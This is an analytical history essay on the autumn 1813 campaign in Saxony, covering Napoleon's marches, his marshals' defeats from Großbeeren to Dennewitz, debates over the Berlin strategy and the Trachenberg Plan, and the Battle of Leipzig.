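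Napoleon did not go to Berlin either. He gave Ney command of the army sent against Berlin and planned to support him from Luckau, but Macdonald, whose army had lost 20,000 men and fallen back towards Bautzen, appealed for help. On 3 September Napoleon set out from Dresden to rescue him with the Guard, Marmont's corps and a cavalry corps. The next day he rode past crowds of Macdonald's stragglers and became so angry that he tried to shoot a village dog that barked at him. When the pistol misfired, he threw it at the dog.

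He attacked that day near Hochkirch, east of Bautzen, but only Blücher's advance guard of 10,000 men was there. Blücher soon learned that Napoleon was attacking and retreated. By the 5th, when the French were approaching Görlitz, Napoleon had understood that Blücher would retreat whenever he came in person. If he followed Blücher into Silesia again, he would leave Dresden exposed again, so he turned back.

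In the early hours of 6 September, Napoleon was in Bautzen. He ordered Marmont and the cavalry to march north towards Berlin, then cancelled the order because the Army of Bohemia was advancing on Dresden again. By evening he was back in the city. Ney, without the promised support, lost the battle of Dennewitz that same day.

This time the Army of Bohemia had clear orders for meeting Napoleon. Schwarzenberg had taken 60,000 Austrians to the east bank of the Elbe to threaten the French following Blücher. Barclay was to advance on Dresden with the Russians and Prussians and spread the story that he was only waiting for siege guns. If Napoleon came, Barclay was to avoid battle and retreat to Teplitz, or further, behind the river Eger.

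Barclay obeyed his orders. On 8 September Napoleon and St Cyr pushed Barclay's troops back from the outskirts of Pirna. On the 9th the French took an old mountain road, hoping to reach Teplitz first, while the Russians retreated along the main road further east. For a while the two columns could see each other. At about eleven the next morning Napoleon looked down from the Geiersberg, a mountain above Teplitz, and saw the Russians and Prussians hurrying into position, but no Austrians.

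St Cyr urged Napoleon to attack. One French division was already halfway down the slope, and engineers were clearing the road for the guns, but some of the artillery had got stuck. Napoleon decided not to attack. St Cyr was astonished that the man who had crossed the Alps with a small army would not take this smaller risk. Ernst von Odeleben, a Saxon officer at Napoleon's headquarters, wrote that Napoleon gave up the attack with great regret after a bad report on the road. A single broken-down gun could have blocked it. Two days earlier, Napoleon had also heard about Dennewitz, and for all he knew Bernadotte was already crossing the Elbe.

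The Allies came closer to disaster here than the lack of a battle suggests. The first two Austrian divisions did not return to Teplitz until the evening of the 11th, so for a day and a half Napoleon faced only about half of the Army of Bohemia. Petre considers it very risky to have split the army across a river that Napoleon could cross whenever he liked. Barclay had retreated as ordered but was still within reach, and a poor mountain road and Ney's defeat probably protected him as much as the plan did.

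Napoleon advanced into the same mountains again in mid-September, and on the 22nd he marched against Blücher for the third time. Neither advance led to a major battle.

### Hunger, raids and sickness

The troops Napoleon took with him did most of the marching. The Guard made a forced march from Silesia in August, then fought at Dresden for two days. From 3 to 6 September it marched almost to Görlitz and back, roughly 160 km. The two marches totalled about 300 km in two weeks, and the second achieved very little except to push Blücher back.

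Napoleon's army was also running out of food. Several hundred thousand men had been in and around Saxony for weeks, returning repeatedly to the same villages, and they could no longer live off the country. After Napoleon left the Geiersberg on 10 September, he could find nowhere to sleep nearby and had to use the parish priest's house at Breitenau, which needed cleaning first.

Supplies therefore had to come from the depots in Dresden and by road from the west, where Cossacks and other Allied raiders attacked the convoys. Guarding against them took many men. In August Napoleon had ordered fortified posts along the Bober to keep Cossacks from crossing. In his note of 30 August he calculated that he would need 10,000 cavalry just to keep the roads open between Dresden, Torgau and Berlin. In September he sent some of the Guard cavalry after raiders around Leipzig, but the raiders defeated it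 on the 28th at Altenburg, south of the city.

Hungry men who slept in the rain fell ill. By late September sickness had taken some 50,000 more men out of the ranks, about twice as many as Ney had lost at Dennewitz.

It is hard to say how much of this the Allied plan caused. Saxony was short of food before the campaign began, and an army as large as Napoleon's would have gone hungry there even in camp. The Allied troops were often cold and hungry too, but the Army of Bohemia could fall back into country the war had hardly touched, while Napoleon could not leave Saxony without giving up Dresden. Allied advances kept making him march back to the city, and the Allies then retreated before he could defeat them.

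On 23 September, during his last march against Blücher, Napoleon admitted in a letter that his army was no longer fed. The next day he began to withdraw his troops to the west bank of the Elbe.

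## The battles against Napoleon's marshals

Between 23 August and 6 September, Napoleon's subordinates lost all five battles they fought without him. Three of them, Großbeeren, Hagelberg and Dennewitz, resulted from his attempts to take Berlin. Macdonald, who lost on the Katzbach, was in Silesia partly to shield the march on Berlin. Only Vandamme's defeat at Kulm, during the pursuit from Dresden, had little to do with Berlin.

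### The plan to take Berlin

Napoleon had wanted to fight in northern Germany since before the spring campaign. On 11 March he outlined a plan to feint towards Dresden, march through Havelberg to Stettin on the Oder with 300,000 men, and reach Danzig in fifteen days. He hoped to free the garrisons there and on the Vistula, and to mix their veterans with his new recruits. But the plan needed some Prussian support, and Prussia declared war on him five days later. Leggiere calls it the "master plan", a name he takes from the historian David Chandler, and thinks Napoleon kept returning to it. Leggiere sees Ney's march north in May and the operation that ended in Oudinot's defeat at Luckau in June as early attempts to carry it out.

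In August Napoleon tried again to take Berlin, this time with a much larger force. Oudinot was to advance from the south with 67,000 men and 216 guns, and bombard the city if it resisted. Davout was to come from Hamburg with 37,500 men. Between them, General Jean-Baptiste Girard would bring 9,000 men from Magdeburg and link up with 5,000 Poles from Wittenberg. Napoleon expected Berlin to fall by 22 August. But Hamburg is about 250 km from Berlin, and Friederich, the Prussian staff historian, pointed out that the three groups were too far apart to help one another in battle.

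Napoleon thought that the loss of Berlin would test the coalition. If his troops then advanced to the Oder and perhaps the Vistula, the Russians might fall back to protect their supply lines and leave the Austrians on their own. He also had a low opinion of the city's defenders, and as late as 2 September he called Bernadotte's army "all this cloud of Cossacks and pack of bad Landwehr".

### Großbeeren

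Bernadotte at first doubted that he could hold Berlin, because Napoleon might come in person and cut the Army of the North off from Swedish Pomerania, on the Baltic coast. At a council of war on 17 August, the Russian general Ferdinand von Wintzingerode suggested falling back and giving up Berlin, as the Russians had given up Moscow. The Prussians said they would defend their capital alone if they had to, and Bernadotte agreed to fight for it.

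The country south of Berlin suited the defence. Only a few roads ran north through the lakes and swamps, but more ran east to west. Bernadotte placed his corps so that one could block the French on their road while the others came to help along the east-west roads.

Oudinot had not recovered from his wounds in Russia and had tried to refuse the command. His army advanced on three roads in heavy rain, with too little cavalry to scout ahead. On 23 August the Allies stopped his columns on the right and left. In the centre, General Jean Reynier and about 18,000 men, most of them Saxons, ran into Bülow at Großbeeren. Bülow had more than 30,000 men and beat Reynier before Oudinot could bring up help.

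The French lost 3,076 men and the Prussians 1,049. Oudinot's losses were less than 5 percent of his army, and Leggiere thinks it could have recovered in a few days. But Oudinot lost heart and retreated to Wittenberg. Napoleon was furious, more about the direction of the retreat than about the defeat. Oudinot could still have covered Macdonald's supply lines from Luckau, but not from Wittenberg.

Bernadotte did not pursue Oudinot's army. Bülow and Bogislav von Tauentzien, the other Prussian corps commander, thought they could have destroyed it, and complained to Blücher and Frederick William. Bernadotte answered that Davout was behind him with about 35,000 men, and that moving south would bring his own army closer to Napoleon while the other Allied armies were still far away.

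Bernadotte's caution was reasonable. Napoleon had left Silesia only on the day of the battle, and Bernadotte could not yet have known where Napoleon was going. But under the Trachenberg Protocol, Bernadotte was supposed to cross the Elbe and march on Leipzig, and Oudinot's retreat gave him a chance to begin. He also wanted to save his Swedish troops for a campaign against Norway, so the Prussians had reason to suspect that his motives were not purely military.

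The plan did little to bring about this battle. Napoleon had ordered the march on Berlin without knowing how the Allies meant to fight, and the Prussians would have defended the city under any plan. The rule did support their decision to fight, since Oudinot was alone and the Army of the North outnumbered him.

### The Katzbach

Only 60,000 to 75,000 of Macdonald's men fought on the Katzbach on 26 August, against 80,000 to 95,000 under Blücher. Both armies were advancing and ran into each other in the rain, with the river in flood. Blücher attacked the French who had already crossed and drove them back towards the water.

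Leggiere's claim that Macdonald pressed his offensive in spite of his orders seems a little unfair. Macdonald's orders were to push Blücher back beyond Jauer first, and he had to cross the Katzbach to do it, though he could have waited for the water to fall.

He lost about 15,000 men in the battle, and many more as his army fell apart on the retreat. Estimates of his losses over the whole operation reach 30,000 men and 103 guns. The Allies lost only about 1,000 killed and wounded in the battle, but by one estimate they lost 22,000 over the whole operation. If that is right, Blücher lost far more men during the retreat, the return and the pursuit than in the battle.

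The plan explains how this battle came about better than it explains the result. Because Blücher had retreated, his army was still fit to attack Macdonald once Napoleon had gone. But no one had planned to catch Macdonald halfway across a flooded river, and in better weather Blücher might have won much less.

### Hagelberg

Girard was still marching to support Oudinot after Oudinot had begun to retreat. On 27 August he was isolated at Hagelberg, south-west of Berlin, with 8,000 infantry, 900 cavalry and 23 guns. The Prussian general Karl Friedrich von Hirschfeld attacked him with about 11,300 men, most of them Landwehr, and some Cossacks joined the attack.

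Hirschfeld's Prussians and Girard's division fought for five hours, at times so closely that men used their muskets as clubs. Girard was badly wounded, and his division broke. He lost about 3,000 killed and wounded and another 3,000 prisoners, roughly two-thirds of his force, while Hirschfeld lost 1,750. The Prussians also picked up 6,000 muskets.

The plan had almost nothing to do with the Allied victory at Hagelberg. Girard was isolated because Napoleon had sent several forces towards Berlin from different directions and one of them had already failed. But when the Allies made the plan, they had assumed that their new troops could beat the French when Napoleon was elsewhere, and at Hagelberg a mostly militia force did so with only a modest advantage in numbers.

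### Kulm

After Dresden, the Army of Bohemia was retreating across the mountains when Vandamme came down into Bohemia with 32,000 to 37,000 men. If he had reached Teplitz, he could have blocked the roads out of the mountains while much of the army was still on them. On 29 August Count Alexander Ostermann-Tolstoy stopped him near Kulm with about 15,000 Russians, but lost his left arm in the fighting.

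The next day Barclay attacked with Russian and Austrian reinforcements. Kleist's Prussian corps, which was also retreating from Dresden, came out of the mountains behind Vandamme and ran into the rear of his column. The Allies captured Vandamme. Leggiere estimates that Vandamme lost about 15,000 men, though other estimates go as high as 25,000. The Allies lost at least 11,000.

The Allied victory at Kulm was partly luck. The Allies were in the mountains because they had fought Napoleon himself at Dresden, contrary to the plan, and had to retreat. Ostermann-Tolstoy then fought a stronger force to protect that retreat. By the second day Vandamme was isolated and badly outnumbered, so attacking him did follow the plan, but almost any general would have done the same.

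### The note of 30 August

In his note of 30 August, Napoleon objected to marching on Prague because it would take him too far from the centre and because he would lose the garrisons on the Oder. Leggiere estimates that Napoleon could have taken at most 160,000 men into Bohemia, too few to outnumber Schwarzenberg's army.

Berlin seemed an easier target, so Napoleon planned to take 30,000 men north from Dresden, join Oudinot's old army and lead the attack himself. Murat would stay behind with four corps to delay the Army of Bohemia, while Macdonald held Blücher on the Neisse. Napoleon expected the fall of Berlin to impress the German princes and erase the memory of the defeats at Großbeeren and the Katzbach. He also thought that the Prussians in Schwarzenberg's army would leave to defend their homes, and that the Russians would fall back if he threatened Poland.

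Napoleon allowed fourteen days to take Berlin, resupply Stettin and return to Saxony, which was very optimistic. Marching to Berlin and back would take about that long by itself, leaving no time for a battle or for reaching Stettin, which is well beyond Berlin. He also had little idea how badly Macdonald's army had fallen apart.

Leggiere thinks that Bernadotte would have retreated with the Army of the North once he was sure Napoleon was coming, and that the Prussians would reluctantly have gone with him. The other two armies would then have attacked the forces left in Saxony, and Napoleon would have had to hurry back. He might well have taken Berlin, but he would still have had three Allied armies to fight.

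### Dennewitz

Ney took over Oudinot's army on 3 September and set out the next day. He marched east because he expected to meet Napoleon at Luckau on the 6th. But Napoleon had gone to rescue Macdonald instead, and no one told Ney.

Marshal Ney moved his whole army along a single road, so his corps arrived at the battlefield one after another. On 6 September, Tauentzien blocked his way near Dennewitz, and Bülow came in from the north. About 45,000 Prussians fought three French corps totaling 45,000 to 60,000 men. For hours, each side gained ground when it received reinforcements, then lost it again.

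Ney joined the fighting and lost sight of the rest of the field. When the French seemed close to winning, he ordered Oudinot's corps out of the line to form a reserve. Oudinot, who already resented serving under him, obeyed. The Prussians took the movement for a retreat and attacked harder. Bernadotte then arrived with more than 45,000 fresh Russian and Swedish troops and massed his artillery against the French left. The French army broke, and the Allied cavalry pursued it into the next day.

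Ney lost about 8,000 killed and wounded and 13,500 prisoners, along with 53 guns and more than 400 wagons. The Prussians lost 9,700 men, while the Russians and Swedes did little of the fighting. Bernadotte's arrangement of the roads made this imbalance likely, since one part of the army had to hold the French until the rest arrived. Most of the allied dead were Bülow's men, which gave the Prussians another reason to distrust Bernadotte.

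The Trachenberg Plan contributed more to the outcome at Dennewitz than to that of any of the other four battles. The advances of two Allied armies kept Napoleon from joining Ney, and the third army defeated Ney. Kuehn calls the plan "perhaps history's first ever coalition operations order", and it worked like one at Dennewitz, where the armies did not have to arrange this by courier. French confusion also helped the Allies, since Ney might have taken another road or waited if he had known that Napoleon was not coming.

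### The losses

Most of the French losses below are Leggiere's figures. The numbers of men are those in or near the battle, not the whole armies.

| Battle | French commander and force | Allied commander and force | French losses | Allied losses | French guns lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Großbeeren, 23 August | Reynier, under Oudinot: about 18,000 | Bülow, under Bernadotte: 32,000–38,000 | 3,076 | 1,049 | 14 |
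| Katzbach, 26 August | Macdonald: 60,000–75,000 | Blücher: 80,000–95,000 | 15,000 | about 1,000 | 103, including the retreat |
| Hagelberg, 27 August | Girard: 8,900 | Hirschfeld: 11,300 | 6,000 | 1,750 | 8 |
| Kulm, 29–30 August | Vandamme: 32,000–37,000 | Ostermann-Tolstoy, then Barclay: 15,000, rising to about 100,000 | 15,000 | about 11,000 | 48–81 |
| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney: 45,000–60,000 | Bülow and Tauentzien: about 45,000, before Bernadotte arrived | 21,500 | 9,700 | 53 |
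| Total | | | about 60,600 | about 24,500 | 226–259 |

Leggiere, following Chandler, writes that Napoleon lost 150,000 men and 300 guns in less than a month after the armistice ended. That was more than a third of the army he started with. The five defeats account for about 40 percent of the men lost. With the highest estimates for the Katzbach, Kulm and Dennewitz, they account for about 87,000 men, or 58 percent.

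The lower count leaves some 89,000 men unaccounted for. About 10,000 were casualties at Dresden, and roughly 5,000 were casualties in the fighting against Blücher from 21 to 23 August. Macdonald may have lost another 5,000 to 15,000 on his retreat. The other 60,000 to 70,000 probably include deserters, stragglers, men captured by Cossacks, men lost in small fights, and soldiers who died of sickness or exhaustion. It's hard to be more exact because the figure of 150,000, which excludes men on the sick list, is a round number without a breakdown.

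Napoleon lost at least three-quarters of the 300 guns in the five defeats, but he may have lost as many men to hunger, marching and desertion as he did in these battles. An army usually loses many guns at once when it has to flee, while it can lose men every day on the march.

### Leggiere and Pelet on Berlin

Leggiere argues that Napoleon largely brought these defeats on himself. By 16 August, Napoleon knew the main Allied army was in Bohemia, and Leggiere thinks the battles would never have happened if Napoleon had concentrated on destroying it. Instead, he committed seven infantry corps and two cavalry corps to taking Berlin or protecting the march there.

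Leggiere thinks Napoleon should have left a single corps of 25,000 men, with Girard and Davout, to hold the Elbe from Torgau to the sea. He would also have given Macdonald a smaller army and kept it on the Spree, closer to Dresden. Cutting Oudinot's force to 25,000 would have freed some 42,000 men, about a third as many as Napoleon had on the second day at Dresden. Leggiere thinks a few more corps at Dresden might have crushed the Army of Bohemia.

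He also doubts that Berlin was worth the effort. Frederick William had kept fighting after he lost the city in 1806. The province around it raised only about 20,500 of the 120,500 Landwehr, compared with 50,000 from Silesia, and British weapons came in through Kolberg on the Baltic. Petre's claim that French occupation of the province would have crippled Prussian recruiting therefore looks exaggerated, at least by August. Many of the men in the garrisons on the Oder and the Vistula, which Napoleon imagined as a reserve of French veterans, were Poles, Italians or Germans, and a large part of the Danzig garrison was sick or exhausted.

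Some contemporaries thought Napoleon wanted revenge. Marmont wrote that passion drove him to strike Prussia first, and Baron Fain, his secretary, wrote that he "never lost sight of Berlin". Prussia had changed sides, and Bernadotte had once been his marshal. Leggiere thinks this probably made an attack on Berlin more attractive to Napoleon, but says no one can know how much it mattered. In his own letters, Napoleon gave military reasons and wrote little about revenge.

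Napoleon's choice of commanders is harder to defend. Oudinot and Ney had failed in the spring, and Leggiere thinks they and Macdonald were fit to command a corps at most. Kuehn suggests that Napoleon kept Davout, a much better general, at Hamburg to limit the flow of British supplies. The aim was sensible, but keeping Davout there was a poor use of him while Ney was leading an army toward Berlin.

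Pelet, the French general who defended Napoleon's spring campaign, also defended the Berlin project. He argued that success there would have given Napoleon control of northern Germany and allowed him to replace the veterans in the fortress garrisons with conscripts and bring them into the field. He claimed that 50,000 Poles were waiting on the Vistula to take up arms, and that Austria's war party would lose support if the Russians and Prussians had to defend their own countries. Pelet thought the plan was still worth trying after Großbeeren, because Oudinot's army had not really been broken and Bernadotte was slow to use his victory. In his view, the strategy was good but was ruined by the defeats of Oudinot and Macdonald, while the defeat at Kulm cancelled out the victory at Dresden.

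Pelet is right about the state of Oudinot's army, and Leggiere's figures support him. But Pelet's case depends on the garrisons, on a Polish rising that might never have come, and on Napoleon staying in the north long enough to win while Blücher and Schwarzenberg attacked the troops he had left behind.

Leggiere has the better argument about Berlin, but he may overestimate what concentration would have achieved. The extra corps would have been most useful at Dresden because the Army of Bohemia stood and fought there. If it had retreated in time, Napoleon would have had to follow it over the mountains with the smaller force that Leggiere considers inadequate. Kulm also fits his argument poorly, because Vandamme was pursuing the main Allied army there, not marching on Berlin.

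If Leggiere is right, Napoleon gave the Allies weak armies to attack, and the plan helped them exploit this and kept him from rescuing his marshals in time. Leggiere concludes that the Allies deserve more praise for their campaign than Napoleon deserves blame for failing to counter it. If Pelet is right that Napoleon's strategy was sound and his marshals ruined it, the plan deserves even more credit, because it was designed to make him depend on them.

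### Bavaria changes sides

Napoleon hoped that taking Berlin would keep the German princes loyal, but the army he sent was defeated at Großbeeren and Dennewitz, and many of its soldiers came from the princes' own states. Only four of its nine infantry divisions were French. Two were Saxon, and Bavaria, Württemberg and Italy had supplied one each. Leggiere thinks that Napoleon used so many foreign troops there partly to spare his own, and that the defeats increased resentment in the states that had supplied them.

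Bernadotte tried to exploit this. He had commanded the Saxons in the war of 1809 and was still popular with them, and after Dennewitz he invited them to change sides. Saxon officers openly drank his health, and their king had to assure Napoleon that the army was still loyal.

Bavaria, one of the strongest states in the Confederation of the Rhine, made overtures to the Allies after Dennewitz. It signed a treaty with Austria at Ried on 8 October, under which it left the Confederation and joined the war against Napoleon, and Austria guaranteed its independence.

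Leggiere treats Bavaria's defection as a consequence of Dennewitz, and the timing supports him, but Bavaria had other reasons to leave. The German princes had been losing confidence in Napoleon since his defeat in Russia, and Austria had an army on the Danube near the Bavarian border. News of Dennewitz also encouraged support for Austria in the Tyrol, which Napoleon had taken from Austria in 1805 and given to Bavaria. The battle probably persuaded the Bavarian government that waiting had become more dangerous than changing sides. Bavaria's change of sides freed the Austrian troops on the Danube and left Napoleon with an enemy south of his road back to France.

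## The convergence on Leipzig and the campaign of 1814

When Napoleon withdrew to the west bank of the Elbe in late September, he still had 260,000 men and 784 guns. According to History of War's *Buildup to the battle of Leipzig, 25 September -15 October 1813*, he hoped to beat the Allied armies one at a time from a more compact position.

The Allies decided to go after Napoleon. Under the Trachenberg Plan, all their armies were eventually to meet at his headquarters, but nobody had written down how they would know he was weak enough to attack, which army should cross the Elbe first, or where it should cross.

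### Blücher's march to the Elbe

Schwarzenberg made the first proposal at a council of war on 13 September. Bennigsen was about to arrive from Poland with his Russians and could take over Blücher's position. Blücher would then come south to guard the mountain passes into Bohemia, while the Army of Bohemia marched on Leipzig, joined Bernadotte there and cut Napoleon's road to France.

Blücher did not want to stay in the mountains. He politely suggested that Bennigsen guard the passes while he marched down the Elbe to join Bernadotte. By Messman's account, Schwarzenberg readily agreed. The change mattered because Bernadotte had been hesitating at the river since Dennewitz. History of War's *Battle of Wartenburg, 3 October 1813* describes him building bridges over the Elbe from mid-September and then removing them. Schwarzenberg was too far away to make him cross, but Bernadotte would find it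 harder to stay behind if Blücher crossed next to him.

Blücher's staff kept the idea so secret that his orders on the evening of 25 September shocked his own army. *The Middle Elbe* (2015), a chapter from a history of the campaign, describes the protest of Dideric Jacob Teyl van Seraskerken, a Dutch-born Russian officer whom Alexander had attached to the headquarters. Teyl, an old friend of Blücher's, argued that the march would break the principles of Radetzky's plan and endanger everything the Allies had gained, and he wanted Blücher to consult his generals. "I do not hold councils of war," Blücher answered. He told Teyl to stick to his job of reporting to the Tsar, and walked out.

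Teyl had a point, because Blücher was leaving Silesia thinly guarded and was about to put a large river behind his army. But under the earlier Trachenberg Protocol, the army from Silesia was supposed to join Bernadotte once it reached the Elbe, so Blücher's move was closer to that plan than Teyl acknowledged.

Blücher reached the Elbe at the village of Elster, opposite Wartenburg. Ney had sent General Henri Bertrand's corps to Wartenburg on 1 October to stop Bülow, who had built two bridges there, but on 3 October Bertrand fought Blücher instead. Yorck's Prussians crossed, got round Bertrand's right and forced him to retreat after a hard fight. The Russians followed, and by nightfall Blücher had 64,000 men on the west bank. Bernadotte crossed further downstream, at Roßlau, over the next two days.

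The French generals nearby fell back to the Mulde, a river that runs north into the Elbe between Wartenburg and Leipzig. Leggiere writes in *The Mulde* (2015) that Ney planned to withdraw ten miles and asked Marmont to bring all his men to Düben. On the 4th Marmont left Leipzig and marched north-east to Eilenburg.

### Napoleon's last strike

Two Allied armies were now close together on Napoleon's side of the Elbe. He left four corps under Murat south of Leipzig to delay Schwarzenberg and two under St Cyr in Dresden, and led the rest down the Mulde. By 9 October he had 140,000 men within reach of Blücher and Bernadotte by Leggiere's figures, or 150,000 by other estimates.

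Blücher and Bernadotte had roughly 125,000 men between them, so under the rules they had to avoid a battle, but they could choose which way to go. Going back over the Elbe would protect Berlin and their supplies but lose everything they had gained by crossing. Going west, over the Mulde and then the Saale, would bring them closer to Schwarzenberg but leave Napoleon between them and home.

Blücher and Bernadotte moved west. Age of Revolution says that they quarrelled over what to do, and presents the march as Blücher's bold response to the approach of Ney's columns on 8 October. *Hide and seek* (2015), another chapter of the campaign history, gives a less heroic account. On the 9th Blücher's headquarters thought the French were heading for Leipzig and was in no hurry, unaware that Napoleon was coming down the Mulde that day. Gneisenau and Müffling ordered the army west because Blücher and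 Bernadotte thought the move would work whatever the French did. The orders sent one Russian corps to Düben, which Napoleon reached the same day.

The second version is more convincing because it follows the orders and reports of that day. Blücher seems to have escaped partly because the march he ordered turned out to be the right one, though his reason for it was mistaken. The choice was still sensible, given that he didn't know where his enemy was.

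Once both armies were behind the Saale, only a corps of mostly Prussian militia stood between Napoleon and Berlin. Leggiere thinks he could have crossed the Elbe, rescued his garrisons from Torgau to Stettin, joined Davout and left all three Allied armies in a part of Saxony with no food left. Murat could probably have escaped to Torgau. But the Allied armies would still have been intact, and France was tired of the war. Napoleon chose to fight at Leipzig, where Schwarzenberg was heading anyway, and Leggiere believes he welcomed the battle after months of chasing enemies who avoided it.

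Blücher spent these days at Halle, north-west of Leipzig, trying to make sense of conflicting reports. According to *Opening round* (2015), deserters said on the night of 12 October that Napoleon was going to Berlin, while patrols reported strong French forces marching towards Halle. A merchant from Leipzig thought there were only 4,000 men in the city. Blücher cancelled an advance on Leipzig planned for the next day and kept his army ready to march either there or to Magdeburg. But he could see that the time for retreating was nearly over, and on 13 October he wrote, in a letter quoted by HistoryNet, that the three armies were now close enough to attack simultaneously.

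### Schwarzenberg's advance

The plan required the Army of Bohemia to advance while Napoleon was busy in the north. It set out in early October, with 45,000 men under Wittgenstein marching through Zwickau and 70,000 Austrians further east through Marienberg. Bennigsen and an Austrian corps under Hieronymus Colloredo stayed behind to watch Dresden.

By 9 October Schwarzenberg knew that Napoleon was too far away to help Murat and that Blücher was in danger. If he had attacked Murat at Borna on the 10th, he could probably have beaten him and taken Leipzig the next day. He would also have cut off Marshal Pierre Augereau, who was bringing reinforcements from the west. Instead he pushed Murat back slowly. The two sides did not fight seriously until the 14th, when their cavalry met at Liebertwolkwitz, just south-east of Leipzig.

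Schwarzenberg's slowness was a worse breach of the plan than anything Teyl had complained about. He faced a weaker force for several days and did not attack it, which left Blücher and Bernadotte to save themselves.

Messman nevertheless credits Schwarzenberg and Radetzky with the most important decision of the campaign, to seek the final battle at Leipzig. Theatrum Belli credits Radetzky with planning how the armies would converge there. The two men deserve credit for choosing Leipzig, which Schwarzenberg had proposed a month earlier. But Blücher chose his own route, and without his march Bernadotte might well have stayed behind the Elbe.

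On 13 October Schwarzenberg issued orders to surround Napoleon at Leipzig, cut off his retreat and destroy his army.

### The ground and the orders

Leipzig was a city of about 30,000 people with a dilapidated wall, where roads met from every direction. On the west side, two rivers, the Elster and the Pleisse, ran through a wide marsh. A causeway about a mile and a half long, with a string of bridges, crossed the marsh to the village of Lindenau, where the road continued towards France. Napoleon had destroyed nearly all the other bridges to protect his flank, so the causeway was his only way out.

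Napoleon's army separated Blücher in the north from Schwarzenberg in the south "like a wedge" (*A battle of the most obstinate and sanguinary class*, 2015). The Trachenberg Plan covered how the Allies were to reach such a battle, but not how to fight it.

Schwarzenberg's first orders for the 16th were poor. He wanted Blücher and the Austrian general Ignaz Gyulai to attack Lindenau from the west with 73,000 men. Another 52,000 would advance through the marsh between the rivers. This would have left 72,000 to face Napoleon in the open country to the south. A river valley would have split the army, as at Dresden, and Napoleon could have held the marsh with a few thousand men while he attacked the southern force.

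Toll and Jomini protested and appealed to Alexander, who refused to let his Russians take part in Schwarzenberg's plan. Schwarzenberg gave way. Blücher was now to attack from the north, and 24,000 men of the Russian and Prussian reserves moved from the marsh to the south. Alexander's interference had done much harm in the spring, but this time it may have saved the Allies from defeat.

The armies began the battle in roughly these strengths:

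| 16 October | Allies | Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| South of the city | 96,500, including 24,000 still on the march | 138,600 |
| Between the rivers | 30,000 | Part of the southern force |
| West, at Lindenau | 19,000 | 3,200 |
| North | 54,500 | 49,500 |
| Total | 200,000 | 191,300 |

### 16 October

This was Napoleon's best chance because the two sides were nearly equal. Another 111,000 Allied soldiers were on their way, while he could expect only 14,000 more. In the south, where he commanded in person, he had 138,600 men against the 96,500 that the Allies could easily bring against him. Under Lanchester's square law, that would make his force about twice as strong if the soldiers were of equal quality.

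The Allies attacked first, when the morning mist began to clear. Their five southern columns were spread over about ten kilometres and could not see one another. Prince Eugen of Württemberg, a general in Russian service, took the village of Wachau at half past nine and lost it by eleven. He held on just behind it, though two-thirds of his men were eventually killed or wounded. Between the rivers, the Austrian general Maximilian von Merveldt lost 4,000 men trying to cross the Pleisse.

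Alexander saw early that the columns were too far apart and ordered up the Russian reserves. He also asked Schwarzenberg, who was with Merveldt, to send the Austrian reserve across the river. Schwarzenberg did not agree until noon.

By then Napoleon was preparing to counter-attack. Macdonald was to outflank the Allied right, and then the rest of the line would attack the centre, supported by a massed battery. Macdonald's men stormed the hill that protected the Allied flank, and most of the southern columns fell back. Napoleon was counting on Marmont's corps and General Joseph Souham's, both north of the city, to finish the attack.

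Marmont had reported enemy troops on the road from Halle, but Napoleon insisted that there was nothing important there and that any attack would come along the Merseburg road, further west. Schwarzenberg's first orders would have sent Blücher by that road. Instead Blücher came from Halle with his whole army, and Marmont had to turn round and fight him at Möckern, on the north-western edge of the city. Yorck's corps took the village towards evening, after losing several thousand men. Two of Souham's divisions reached Napoleon, but too late to be of much use. Bertrand could not help Napoleon because he had to hold Lindenau against Gyulai.

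In the afternoon, French cavalry broke through almost to where Alexander was watching before the Allied reserves stopped it. If fresh infantry had followed the cavalry, the French might have split the Allied centre. History of War's *First Day of the battle of Leipzig, 16 October 1813* calls the day a hard-fought draw and Napoleon's last chance of a significant victory in Germany.

Blücher's attack at Möckern followed the plan's rule of attacking Napoleon's marshals when he was elsewhere, but on a battlefield a few kilometres wide. While Napoleon was in the south, Blücher attacked the marshal facing him in the north and kept that marshal from reinforcing Napoleon. Without this attack, Napoleon might have won in the south, but it is less clear that he would have won the campaign. The Army of Bohemia had already survived its defeat at Dresden, and this time large Coalition reinforcements were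 only a day or two away.

### 17 and 18 October

There was little fighting on the 17th. Napoleon had captured Merveldt the evening before and sent him to Emperor Francis with an offer to negotiate, which the Allies ignored. Reynier brought Napoleon his last reinforcements, 14,000 men. On the Allied side, Bennigsen arrived with 31,000, Colloredo with 19,000 and Bernadotte with 61,000, though some of these troops did not reach the field until the 18th.

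Napoleon would probably have done better to retreat on the 17th. He may have hoped that Francis, his father-in-law, would negotiate, and he knew that leaving Leipzig meant losing Germany. Whatever his reasons, the delay turned an almost equal battle into a very unequal one:

| Estimate for the whole battle | Allies | Napoleon | Allied losses | French losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sked | 361,000 | 202,000 | 54,000 | 60,000 |
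| Leggiere | 365,000 | 195,000 | 54,000 | 73,000 |

Adding up the separate forces gives a lower Allied total, about 316,000 against 205,000 French. Even with this lower total, the Allies were more than twice as strong under the square law, and they had about twice as many guns and cavalry. Prisoners may account for the gap between the two figures for French losses. They are hard to count because the French left so many sick and wounded in the city.

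On 18 October the Allies attacked in six columns from almost every side. Bernadotte's army was to fill the gap between Blücher and Schwarzenberg, but he first insisted on reinforcements from Blücher. According to History of War's *Third day of the battle of Leipzig, 18 October 1813*, Blücher handed over two Russian corps and went with them to make sure Bernadotte used them.

Langeron, who commanded one of these corps, described the fighting at Schönefeld, a village north-east of the city. He had just taken it and was still regrouping his scattered troops when Ney's men charged in five columns and drove them out. Langeron let the fleeing men pass through the gaps between his reserves, then sent the reserves in and expelled the French, who were now scattered too. Both sides could counterattack like this, but the Allies had far more fresh troops.

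During the day several thousand Saxons in Napoleon's army defected to the Allies. By evening Napoleon still held the city, but he was running out of ammunition and had no reserves left.

### Napoleon's escape

The French retreated over the causeway during the night and the next morning, while a rearguard held the suburbs. Around midday on the 19th the Allies broke into the city. A French corporal had orders to blow up the main bridge when the enemy approached, and he did so while thousands of his own side were still in Leipzig. Many drowned trying to swim the Elster. Schwarzenberg told his wife that the Allies had captured 200 guns, 800 wagons and tens of thousands of men. They also captured the King of Saxony.

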